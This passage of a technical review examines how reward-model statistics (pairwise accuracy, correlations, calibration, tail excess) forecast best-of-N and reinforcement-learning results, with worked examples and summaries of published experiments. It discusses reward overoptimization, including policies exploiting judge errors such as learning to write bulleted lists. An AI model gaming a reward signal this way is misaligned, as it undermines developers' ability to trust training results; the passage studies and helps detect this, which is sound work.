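Suppose the true outcomes of a policy's responses range evenly from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues compared several patterns of error in this setting, and the three reward models below are variations on theirs:

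- Model A reverses the order of the best 30% of responses and gets everything else right.
- Model B reverses the order of the worst 30% and gets everything else right.
- Model C puts the best 10% at the top in the correct order, and orders the rest at random.

If each score equals the response's score quantile u, the scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the Pearson and Spearman correlations are equal.

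Model A gets a pair wrong only if both responses come from the best 30%, which happens for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of pairs. Model B gets the same share wrong, but for pairs where both responses come from the worst 30%, so both models have a pairwise accuracy of 0.91. Model C correctly ranks every pair that includes a response from the best 10% (19% of pairs) and half of the other 81%, for an accuracy of 0.595.

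When scores and outcomes are both spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation equals 1 minus six times the average squared difference between them. Inside a reversed block of width 0.3, the differences are spread evenly from −0.3 to 0.3, and their average square is 0.03. The block holds 30% of the responses, so the average over all responses is 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009, and the correlation is 1 − 0.054 = 0.946 for both A and B. For C, the average squared difference is 0.1215, so the correlation is 0.271.

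The best-of-N values follow from the response curves by the integral in the previous section. Q(u) equals u wherever a model orders responses correctly. It is 1.7 − u above u = 0.7 for A, 0.3 − u below u = 0.3 for B, and 0.45 below u = 0.9 for C. Integrating gives

A: V(N) = 1.7(1 − 0.7^N) − (1 − 2 × 0.7^(N+1)) × N/(N + 1)

B: V(N) = N/(N + 1) − 0.3^(N+1) × (N − 1)/(N + 1)

C: V(N) = 0.45 × 0.9^N + (1 − 0.9^(N+1)) × N/(N + 1)

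| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.595 |
| Correlation | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.271 |
| Tail excess, top 10% of scores | +0.25 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.545 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.761 | 0.799 | 0.623 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.785 | 0.889 | 0.738 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.758 | 0.941 | 0.868 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.715 | 0.985 | 0.984 |

Model A's value peaks at 0.786 when N is 7, then declines towards 0.70, because it gives its highest scores to the worst of the best 30%. Model B's value is almost the same as a perfect reward model's from N = 4 onwards.

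Statistics computed over the whole range weight errors at both ends equally, so they do not distinguish A from B. Calibration error has the same weakness. If we read each score as a forecast of the outcome, the average gap between score and outcome is 0.045 for both models. Only the signed gap near the top differs, because A overestimates the top 10% by 0.20 on average while B is exactly right.

The two models also tie at best-of-2. In this setting the best-of-2 value is 1/2 + r/6, where r is the correlation, because the weight on each quantile increases linearly with the quantile when N is 2. At larger N the weight curves upwards, so the correlation no longer determines the result.

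A statistic computed only on the top 10% has the opposite problem. It rates C and B equally, because both have the same tail excess and order that slice perfectly. But under best-of-4, C yields 0.62, compared with 0.80 for B and 0.76 for A. About 66% of the time, none of the four candidates is in the top 10%, and C then picks at random. C overtakes A only when the number of candidates reaches 10.

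Measuring tail excess over roughly the top 1/N of scores puts A, B and C in the right order in both cases. For best-of-4, tail excess over the top quarter is +0.325 for A, +0.375 for B and +0.15 for C. For best-of-64, tail excess over the top 1/64 is +0.21 for A and +0.49 for both B and C.

Reinforcement learning gives results similar to those of best-of-9 sampling. With a KL penalty of coefficient λ, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of a response with score u by a factor proportional to e^(u/λ). When λ is 0.1, the average outcome is 0.78 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.77 for C, and the KL divergence is 1.3, about the same as for best-of-9.

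Model A's fault does no harm to a developer who keeps the top 30% of responses as training data. The developer would keep the same responses using A or B, with an average outcome of 0.85, compared with 0.62 using C.

In practice, accuracy can also improve on better responses without improving on worse ones. Zhang and colleagues scored responses with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks. They refined the rubrics by having another language model find the differences between two sample answers. Accuracy on pairs of better responses was 45.8% when the sample answers came from a stronger model and 42.2% when they came from a weaker one. On pairs of worse responses, it was 66.7% with the stronger model and 67.9% with the weaker one. Accuracy can fall below 50% because ties counted as errors. With 1,000 prompts, the difference on worse responses is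 small enough to be chance, but averaging both kinds of pair would still have understated the improvement on better responses.

### Equal correlation with different kinds of error

Models A and B make errors in different places. Reward models with equal correlations can also differ in how the size of their errors varies, which again leads to different results among the highest-scoring outputs.

Suppose half of all responses are good (outcome 1) and half are bad (outcome 0). The score is the outcome plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and outcome is 0.45 whatever the shape of the error distribution, because the correlation depends only on the variances.

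A response that scores 5 is either a good one with an error of 4 or a bad one with an error of 5. Since good and bad responses are equally common, the odds depend on how much rarer an error of 5 is than an error of 4. If errors follow a normal distribution, it is 90 times rarer, so the response is almost certainly good. Under a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a constant factor with each extra point, it is 4.1 times rarer. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values much more often, it is only 2.3 times rarer. The chance that a response is good therefore changes with its score in three different ways:

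| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | 92% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 60% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 80% | 52% |

Pairwise accuracy would be misleading here because it rises as the errors become heavier-tailed. On pairs of one good and one bad response, it is 0.76 with normal errors, 0.79 with Laplace errors and 0.83 with Student's t errors. When the variance is fixed, a distribution with a few very large errors must have smaller typical errors, so the reward model orders ordinary pairs more accurately.

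Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any outcome with a lowest and a highest possible value, provided that the error is independent of the outcome. Let h be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls with each extra point of error. A huge score needs a slightly smaller error if the response is good, and h measures how much more likely each point saved makes that explanation. What happens to the response curve Q(u) as u approaches 1 depends on what happens to h for very large errors:

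- If h grows without limit, as for normal errors, Q(u) approaches the highest possible outcome.
- If h settles at a positive constant, as for Laplace errors, Q(u) levels off at (average of R e^(hR)) / (average of e^(hR)), where R is the true outcome. In the example h is √2, which gives the 80% in the table.
- If h shrinks to zero, as for Student's t errors, an extreme score says nothing about the outcome, and Q(u) returns to the average over all responses.

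The same limits apply to best-of-N. With normal or Laplace errors, it never gets worse as N grows, whatever the distribution of outcomes. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the value of a random response, so if any finite N beats a random response, some finite N is best. When half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 5 for Student's t errors with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors barely changes these values.

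Even in the favourable case, outcomes improve slowly as N grows. With normally distributed errors and evenly spread outcomes, the shortfall from the best possible outcome eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log N), so halving it means increasing N from 10 to roughly 10,000.

An earlier paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), reached a similar conclusion for a different kind of selection, in which a developer accepts any response that scores above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. If the errors are independent of the outcomes and have a much heavier tail, the average accepted outcome returns to the overall average. If the errors have a sufficiently light tail and outcomes have no upper limit, the average accepted outcome grows without bound.

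The good result requires the errors to be independent of the outcomes. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. The score is exactly right for outcomes below −1 or above 1, but has normal errors with a variance of 4 for outcomes in between. The errors average zero at every outcome, and none are heavy-tailed. Still, at very high thresholds, nearly every accepted response has a mediocre outcome and a large error. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average accepted outcome, but the correct limit is 1, because the largest outcomes in the middle band need the smallest errors to pass. With either limit, the average does not grow indefinitely as the threshold rises.

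It is uncertain whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores an open reward model, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the highest score they found was only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it. True outcomes declined under optimization in experiments by Gao and colleagues, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on the outcome.

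### Testing the theorem on simulated reward models

Gui and colleagues tested the theorem by simulating best-of-N with N up to 512. Outcomes were spread evenly around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The researchers scaled the errors to produce six correlations between 0.5 and 0.95, and drew 20,000 sets of candidates for each combination of correlation and error type. They counted a decline only if the drop from the peak to N = 512 was larger than sampling error could explain.

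With normal errors, the true outcome kept rising at all six correlations. With Laplace errors, it levelled off without a clear decline. With Student's t errors of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, the outcome declined at every correlation, including 0.95. A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller. At 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and shrank the drop from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of outcome. So a reward model with a correlation of 0.95 can peak at N = 32 if its errors are heavy-tailed, while one with a correlation of 0.5 and normal errors is still improving at N = 512.

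The simulations also show that a test with a finite N can miss an eventual decline. Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed, so the true outcome must eventually return to the average, but it was still rising at N = 512. With 10 degrees of freedom, the results were mixed. Declines were also less common when outcomes were normally distributed (17 of 54 conditions) than when they were evenly spread (24 of 54). Normal outcomes have no upper limit, so an extremely good response can compete with one whose score contains an extremely large error.

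### Larger errors on bad outputs

Normally distributed errors can also make the true outcome decline if they are larger for bad responses than for good ones. In other simulations, Gui and colleagues made the standard deviation of the error about seven times as large for the worst responses as for the best. The true outcome then peaked at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32 for correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and by N = 512 it had fallen 0.60 to 1.94 below its peak. The highest possible outcome was 1.73, so a drop of 1.94 means best-of-512 did worse than a random choice. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, there was no clear decline up to N = 512. When good responses had the larger errors instead, the outcome kept rising at all six correlations.

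In the failing condition with a correlation of 0.8, pairwise accuracy was 0.828, close to the 0.80 or so that this correlation would imply for normally distributed data. A developer who compared the correlation with the accuracy would have found neither alarming.

At extreme scores, the responses with the largest errors dominate, even if they are the worst ones. This is because the log probability of a score s depends on the error's standard deviation through a term in s², but on the true outcome through a term in s. When s doubles, the first term quadruples and the second only doubles. If errors are equally large for the best and worst responses, the s² terms cancel and the better responses dominate. Gui and colleagues saw no decline in that case.

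Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the same effect for answers that are either right or wrong. Going from one sample to two helps exactly when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. That is pairwise accuracy. At large N the result depends on whether the highest of the right answers' scores exceeds the highest of the wrong answers' scores. With normal scores, wrong answers eventually win if their scores have the larger standard deviation, even if their average is lower. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

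N* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Suppose right answers score 1 on average and wrong answers 0, and the right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. Raising the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores from 1.25 to 1.5 lowers pairwise accuracy from 0.73 to 0.71, a drop that could easily pass for noise, but it reduces N*, the safe number of samples, from about 3,000 to about 7.

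Yano and colleagues checked six reward models on three collections of answers to mathematics problems. Right answers had the higher average score in all 18 combinations, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Even so, accuracy averaged over all problems was still rising at N = 8,192 for the four reward models whose results they tabulate in full. Variance measures spread in both directions, and in 12 of the 18 combinations the wrong answers' scores had their longer tail on the low side, where it does no harm. A larger variance among wrong answers is therefore weak evidence of a fault by itself, but it is a reason to label some of the top-scoring responses.

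### Disagreements in real reward models

Gui and colleagues also found cases where pairwise accuracy and tail excess disagree in real reward models. On MBPP+, a collection of short programming tasks, Eurus-RM-7B ordered 53.7% of pairs correctly and a Skywork model based on Llama ordered 51.4% correctly, both slightly better than chance. But the four programs that each model scored highest out of 32 were correct less often than a random program, by 1.4 percentage points for Eurus and 2.8 for Skywork. Both models reached their best result at N = 2.

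Another comparison used 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and deliberately paired each answer with the wrong question. A 4-billion-parameter Skywork model had a higher pairwise accuracy than the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 reward model (0.639 against 0.613) but a lower tail excess over the top 1% (+0.005 against +0.023). When the Skywork model scored the answers without any question, its accuracy was slightly lower than with the correct question (0.799 against 0.812), but its tail excess was slightly higher (+0.101 against +0.084).

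These differences are small, and on the programming tasks the models with the worst tails also had low pairwise accuracy. Faults like model A's, where pairwise accuracy is high but the model predicts poorly among the highest-scored outputs, appeared clearly only in the simulations.

### What a disagreement means

When one statistic gets worse and another holds steady, the difference narrows down the cause, but only if both statistics come from the same labelled responses and the change is too large to be chance. A drop in tail excess may not mean the reward model has got worse, because tail excess also shrinks as the policy improves. If 95% of all responses are correct, tail excess cannot exceed 0.05, however good the reward model is.

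| Gets worse | Holds steady | Likely meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | A few extreme scores, or a more curved relation between score and outcome | True outcomes of the responses with extreme scores |
| Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | The order of ordinary responses has got worse, and a few outliers are holding the Pearson correlation up | Pearson correlation without the outliers |
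| Pearson correlation and pairwise accuracy | Average outcome at each score | Responses have become more alike | Spread of scores, and accuracy by size of gap |
| Calibration error | Pairwise accuracy | The scale of the scores has changed | Acceptance thresholds, combined rewards and the KL penalty; best-of-N is unaffected |
| Pairwise accuracy | Calibration error | Score gaps have narrowed, and the stated probabilities correctly reflect harder pairs | Whether the policy's responses are now closer in quality |
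| Within-prompt correlation | Pooled correlation | The reward model still recognizes easy prompts but is worse at choosing between responses to one prompt | Recovery under best-of-N |
| Tail excess | Pairwise accuracy | Errors have moved to the top of the score range, as in model A | The top-scoring responses themselves, and whether a smaller N does better |
| Pairwise accuracy | Tail excess | Errors lie lower in the range, as in models B and C | Best-of-N value at the N in use, since weak selection still suffers |
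| Tail excess over the top 1% | Tail excess over the top 10% | A narrow fault that large N will expose | More labels at the very top before raising N |
| Pairwise accuracy inside the top slice | Tail excess | The top-scoring responses are still good, but their order is wrong | Whether best-of-N has stopped gaining from extra samples |
| Recovery | Tail excess | The reward model gives low scores to some of the best responses | Scores of the truly best responses, from labels chosen regardless of score |

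## How well each statistic has forecast the result of optimization

Researchers can test a statistic by computing it for several reward models, optimizing a policy against each one, and checking whether the reward models with better values led to better outcomes. Few teams have done this because each reward model needs its own optimization run, which takes a lot of compute.

### Ten statistics compared on the same runs

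Wen and colleagues compared the most statistics. They trained ten reward models with 8 billion parameters on a mixture of eight public preference datasets, flipping a different share of the labels at random for each model. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies for it, which gave 90 pairs. They optimized a policy, Llama 3 8B Instruct, against each reward model on 2,733 prompts, once with best-of-N (N = 1,280) and once with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty.

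They measured the result as a share of the possible gain:

share of gain = (outcome after optimizing the proxy − starting outcome) / (outcome after optimizing the truth − starting outcome).

Policy regret is the missing share. The formula resembles Landesberg's recovery, but it also applies to training. Wen and colleagues then computed each statistic on five responses per prompt and checked how well it ranked the reward models by regret. A value of 1 in this table would mean a perfect forecast of the ranking:

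| Statistic on five responses per prompt | Forecast of best-of-1,280 | Forecast of PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Recovery under best-of-5 | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Reciprocal of the top-scoring response's true rank | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Chatterjee's xi | 0.677 | 0.688 |
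| Pairwise accuracy, only two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Apart from calibration error, the statistics are too close to rank. Redrawing the test responses moved most of these figures by 0.01 to 0.05, which is as large as the gaps between them. Xi has the highest values, but tracking it alone would be dangerous. It measures how much the score rank jumps between responses that are neighbours in the true order, so a reward model that completely reverses that order gets the same xi as a perfect one.

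The measures that concentrate on the top did no better than tau, but this experiment was a weak test of them. Best-of-1,280 returns a response from the top 0.1% of scores 72% of the time, and a test with five responses per prompt provides almost no information about that slice. Random label flips also probably make a reward model worse across the whole range of quality, so the ten reward models made this way are unlikely to include one like model A in the earlier example, whose faults are all at the top.

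Calibration error forecast the results poorly, as the theory predicts. Best-of-N doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, and neither does the best policy under PPO when there is no KL penalty. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether calibration matters when there is a penalty.

A forecast of 0.66 helps a developer choose a reward model, but picking the one with the highest tau often misses the best one. Wen and colleagues scored such choices by the reciprocal of the resulting policy's rank, so 1 means always getting the best policy and 0.5 is the score for always getting the second best. For best-of-N, choosing by tau scored 0.67 and choosing by calibration error scored 0.36, while choosing at random from the nine reward models would average 0.31.

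Reward models with similar accuracy could also differ in whether they led to overoptimization. The true outcome hardly fell with more best-of-N optimization when the reward model trained on clean labels was used as the truth. It declined with nearly every proxy when the truth was instead the reward model trained with 15% of labels flipped.

### Which responses and prompts to test on

The choice of test data changed the forecasts more than the choice of statistic did. On the original pairs in RewardBench, where different language models wrote the responses, accuracy forecast best-of-N regret with a correlation of 0.75 and PPO regret with 0.61. Wen and colleagues expected responses sampled from the policy itself to work better. Those responses gave correlations of 0.64 for best-of-N, the lowest among the four language models they tried as sources of responses, and 0.65 for PPO, the highest.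 The uncertainties are about 0.04, so neither result is strong evidence for or against using the policy's own responses.

How well accuracy forecast the result of optimization depended more on the true quality of the test responses than on their source. Wen and colleagues sorted the responses to each prompt by true outcome, divided them into bins, and built test sets that took the better response of each pair from one bin and the worse response from another. Accuracy forecast best-of-N results most reliably when the better response came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, the most useful pairs combined a high-ranked response with a middle-ranked one. They suggest this is because PPO optimizes more aggressively and moves the policy toward responses with high true outcomes, among which the reward model has to make finer distinctions.

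The bins group responses by true outcome, not by score, so this result is about the responses with the best true outcomes. It supports checking a reward model on good responses before reinforcement learning. It doesn't show whether accuracy among the top-scoring responses forecasts the result of optimization, because a bad response with a very high score would be in a low bin.

The test prompts should resemble the prompts the policy will be given. For best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with regret on mathematics prompts, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy in the four other categories. But under PPO, mathematics accuracy had the weakest correlation with mathematics regret, at 0.15. Wen and colleagues think different kinds of prompt may influence each other during PPO training. As the share of reworded test prompts grew, the PPO forecasts weakened steadily,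 while the best-of-N forecasts changed less.

When the total number of scored responses was fixed, using more responses per prompt usually gave better forecasts than using more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the sample grew. When the number of human comparisons was fixed instead, extra responses per prompt still improved forecasts for best-of-N, with quickly diminishing returns, but made no clear difference for PPO.

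The rank correlation between accuracy and the result of PPO also varied with the KL penalty. It was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.67 with a coefficient of 0.05, and 0.63 with a coefficient of 0.10. However, the main experiment gave 0.61 for what appears to be the same setting without a penalty. That difference of 0.13 between two versions of one experiment makes these correlations a weak basis for choosing a penalty.

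### Votes from people after training

Wen and colleagues' main experiments used another reward model as the truth, while Frick and colleagues used human votes. Frick and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately with each of nine well-known reward models. The starting model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the response the reward model scored highest, as the preferred response, with one at a randomly chosen rank, as the rejected response. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

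The nine trained models scored between 1,172 and 1,216 points on Chatbot Arena's scale, where a gap of 44 points means the better model wins about 56% of votes. The untrained model scored 1,178. Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement, including the largest, Nemotron-4, with 340 billion parameters.

Frick and colleagues tested which statistics could have forecast the final scores by computing them on 16,038 earlier human votes from their benchmark, *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (PPE). The share of votes that a reward model predicted correctly was the best forecaster, with a headline correlation of 0.77. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau had correlations near zero.

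This result is compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that rho, tau and accuracy forecast equally well, because the two teams ranked different things. Wen and colleagues ranked five responses to one prompt. The votes in PPE compare responses from 20 language models, and Frick and colleagues compared each reward model's ranking of those 20 models with people's ranking. Averaging over thousands of votes hides a reward model's errors on individual responses, but DPO learns from individual responses. The best of the nine reward models, Athene-RM-70B, had a rho of 0.93 for the ranking of language models but predicted only 67% of individual votes correctly.

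With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the interval around a correlation of zero runs from −0.66 to 0.66, so the two overlap. When the strongest correlation is picked from many statistics and categories, luck probably contributed to it.

Frick and colleagues divided the votes into six categories, such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts, and put the reward models' results in each category on a common scale. They then summarized each reward model by a low quantile of its six results instead of the average. For almost every statistic, the forecast improved as the summary moved towards the weakest category, and for accuracy it peaked at 0.80. They attribute this to a policy's ability to exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. The statistics all come from the same votes and the same nine reward models, so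 their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Still, recording the lowest category result takes no extra labeling.

PPE also contains 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and a program can check whether each response is correct. On these prompts, a reward model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones forecast the votes better than the height of its best-of-N curve did, either at the peak or at N = 32. This counts somewhat against measures based on the top-scoring responses, but DPO is a mild test of them because all the training pairs came from the starting model, so the policy never had the chance to write new responses that exploited the reward model. Frick and colleagues say that the best-of-N measures may be more informative for algorithms with a greater risk of overoptimization.

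Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. The team had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, and this restricted range of scores would by itself push the correlation towards zero. With only nine data points, chance can easily push it below zero.

### Best-of-N on answers that a program can check

Malik and colleagues tested a much wider range, comparing 113 reward models. An 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average result of picking the top-scoring response. Accuracy on the factual questions gave the best forecasts overall, and accuracy in mathematics was especially useful for forecasting results in mathematics and code. The researchers deliberately chose a fairly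 weak policy because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference. Forecasts are therefore likely to be weaker for a developer with a strong policy.

You can't tell from a high correlation across 113 reward models which of them will get worse as N grows. Gui and colleagues examined that question with PPE's sets of 32 responses, which come from four language models. They tested 13 reward models on each of five tasks: programming (MBPP+), mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and instruction following. The tail excess of the four highest-scoring responses was negative in six of the 65 cases, all of them on MBPP+.

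The audit then turned the statistic into a decision:

1. Split the prompts for each case into two halves.
2. Compute the tail excess on one half. If it is negative, find the N between 1 and 32 that gives the best outcome on that half, and cap N there. Otherwise keep N = 32.
3. Measure on the other half what the cap gains or loses.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

This gives 130 tests. In each, the researchers also computed the best N on the first half, even when the tail excess was not negative, and checked whether capping N at that value clearly helped on the second half. It did in only nine tests, eight on MBPP+ and one on a set of science questions. They summarized each statistic by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random test where the cap helped as riskier than a random test where it did not. Tail excess had an AUC of 0.983 and rank accuracy 0.972, but the 95% interval for the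 difference, −0.003 to 0.042, includes zero. A statistic that used only the spread of the highest scores, without labels, had an AUC of 0.355, worse than guessing.

Changing the width of the slice changed the AUC about as much as switching statistics did. The AUC was 0.972 for the top two responses and 0.976 for the top eight. Using the top two also produced a seventh negative case, on the science questions, while using the top eight made one of the six negative cases slightly positive.

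The cap raised the share of correct answers by an average of 9.2 percentage points in the six negative cases, with an interval from 5.2 to 13.8. The average gain over all 65 cases was 0.85 points, because the other 59 kept N = 32. A softer rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring responses also gained 9.2 points in the six cases, so the cap's advantage is that it is simpler.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best N | Gain from cap (points) |
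|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 16.5 |

For the last four reward models in the table, the best N is 1, which means not using the reward model at all. Rank accuracy supports the same conclusion, because all four order fewer than half of the pairs correctly. The two statistics disagree only for Eurus and Skywork, and only the gain for Eurus remained significant after Gui and colleagues corrected for testing many cases. Eurus is therefore the only evidence that tail excess can reveal a problem in a real reward model that accuracy doesn't, and its accuracy of 0.537 would worry most developers anyway.

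The average can also be misleading if it mixes policies. With Eurus, the tail excess on MBPP+ was +0.130 for programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. In the other five negative cases, the sign also differed between policies. A developer who computed the statistic on someone else's collection of responses could therefore cap N unnecessarily or fail to cap it when needed. The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to run without a syntax error, which may be why the reward models overrated them.

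Larger pools gave similar results. Gui and colleagues had four reward models score 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics collections. The share of correct answers did not clearly fall by N = 256 in any of the eight combinations. They produced a failure by giving the Tulu 3 reward model only the answers, placed where the user's question normally goes. The share of correct answers then peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6 points, and tail excess over the top 1% went from +0.054 to −0.031. But pairwise accuracy also fell, from 0.741 to 0.581, so tracking either statistic would have revealed the problem.

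### Accurate reward models that trained poor policies

The results of reinforcement learning are harder to forecast than those of best-of-N. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 SFT with PPO, using 17 of their own reward models, and averaged the results over nine benchmarks. The starting policy averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | Accuracy score on RewardBench 2 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
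| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same family and prompts, but low accuracy | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different starting model or different training prompts | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

Very low accuracy reliably predicted poor PPO scores, but above about 50, higher accuracy did not lead to higher scores. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest accuracy of the 17 and the best results under best-of-16, yet all three produced lower PPO scores than any of the nine matched reward models, by 3.1 to 5.0 points. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap, and four other benchmark scores showed the same pattern.

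Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the worst three. Reporting only the first figure would be correct but would mislead a developer choosing between good reward models, because among the other 14, higher accuracy tended to go with worse PPO results.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a developer should copy the recipe of a good reward model and apply it to the policy's own model family, instead of downloading the top model from a leaderboard. They reported the best checkpoint from each run. This is a reasonable way to compare what the reward models can achieve, but it hides any later decline, so these results are weak evidence about which reward models lead to overoptimization.

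*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper failure of accuracy to forecast the result of optimization. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, two of the reward models it studied, write out their reasons before choosing the better of two responses. Their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Each was then used to train Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving on outside tests, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

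The difference was in the reasons the judges gave for their choices. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair and checked whether the judge's explanation named the same decisive points. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that did not match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a judge might pick the more sympathetic reply but give its bulleted list as the reason. The policy can then learn to write lists during training.

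Lai and colleagues define a *fidelity score* as the share of all pairs on which both the choice and the reason are right. On the three benchmarks, its correlation with the policies' average results was 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone.

The contrast between those numbers is less decisive than it looks. The correlations appear to rest on seven judges, including RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed. For the other six, the published figures give accuracy a correlation of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the benchmark, and the fidelity score reaches 0.90 on the benchmark where accuracy reaches 0.81. Lai and colleagues also trained two of those six judges to give matching reasons. Even so, a single collapse that accuracy failed to forecast matters to someone monitoring a training run, and an average over well-behaved reward models hides such cases. The fidelity score can't be used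 for an ordinary reward model, which returns a number without reasons.

### What these experiments have not tested

| Study | Reward models | Optimization | Source of the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-1,280 and PPO | Another reward model |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-N, 17 for PPO | Best-of-16 and PPO | Benchmark scores |
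| Gui and colleagues | 13, on five tasks | Best-of-N up to 32 | Automatic checks |
| Lai and colleagues | About 7 | Reinforcement learning | Benchmark scores |

Only Frick and colleagues had people judge the optimized policies. The policy in every training experiment had about 8 billion parameters. Most of the reward models and policies date from 2024, including those in the audit that Gui and colleagues published in 2026. Models now write better responses that are harder to tell apart, and the statistics' forecasts might be more or less accurate on such responses.

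A more basic limit is the small number of reward models. With nine reward models, a statistic unrelated to regret would have a rank correlation with it anywhere between −0.7 and 0.7 in 95% of experiments. Wen and colleagues have 90 pairings, but these reuse the same ten models. How the reward models differ also matters. When Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of flipping labels, the reward models closely resembled each other and accuracy forecast regret much less well.

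All five teams also optimized only once and compared different reward models at one moment, whereas a monitor follows one reward model as the team retrains both it and the policy. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a fall in pairwise accuracy from 0.72 to 0.68 between two months forecasts a worse policy. To find out, a team would have to record the same statistics before every round of training and then measure, with fresh human labels, how much the policy improved.

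## The argument that accuracy at the top is what optimization exploits

The case for watching the top-scoring outputs first has four steps:

1. Optimization moves a policy's outputs towards responses with high scores.
2. The result of optimization therefore depends mainly on the true outcomes of those responses.
3. Correlation, pairwise accuracy and calibration error average over the whole score range, so they mostly describe responses that the optimized policy rarely produces.
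4. A developer should therefore watch the top of the score range before anything else.

### How much weight training puts at the top

Best-of-N favours high scores by design, and the best-of-N identity gives the exact weights. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the weights come from the factor e^(score/λ), by which the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability before rescaling. If the starting policy's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of the new policy's outputs that comes from the old top 10% of scores is

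(1 − e^(−0.1/λ)) / (1 − e^(−1/λ)).

| λ | KL divergence | Best-of-N with similar KL | Share from the old top 10% | Share from the old bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | less than best-of-2 | 15% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | best-of-4 | 40% | 8% |
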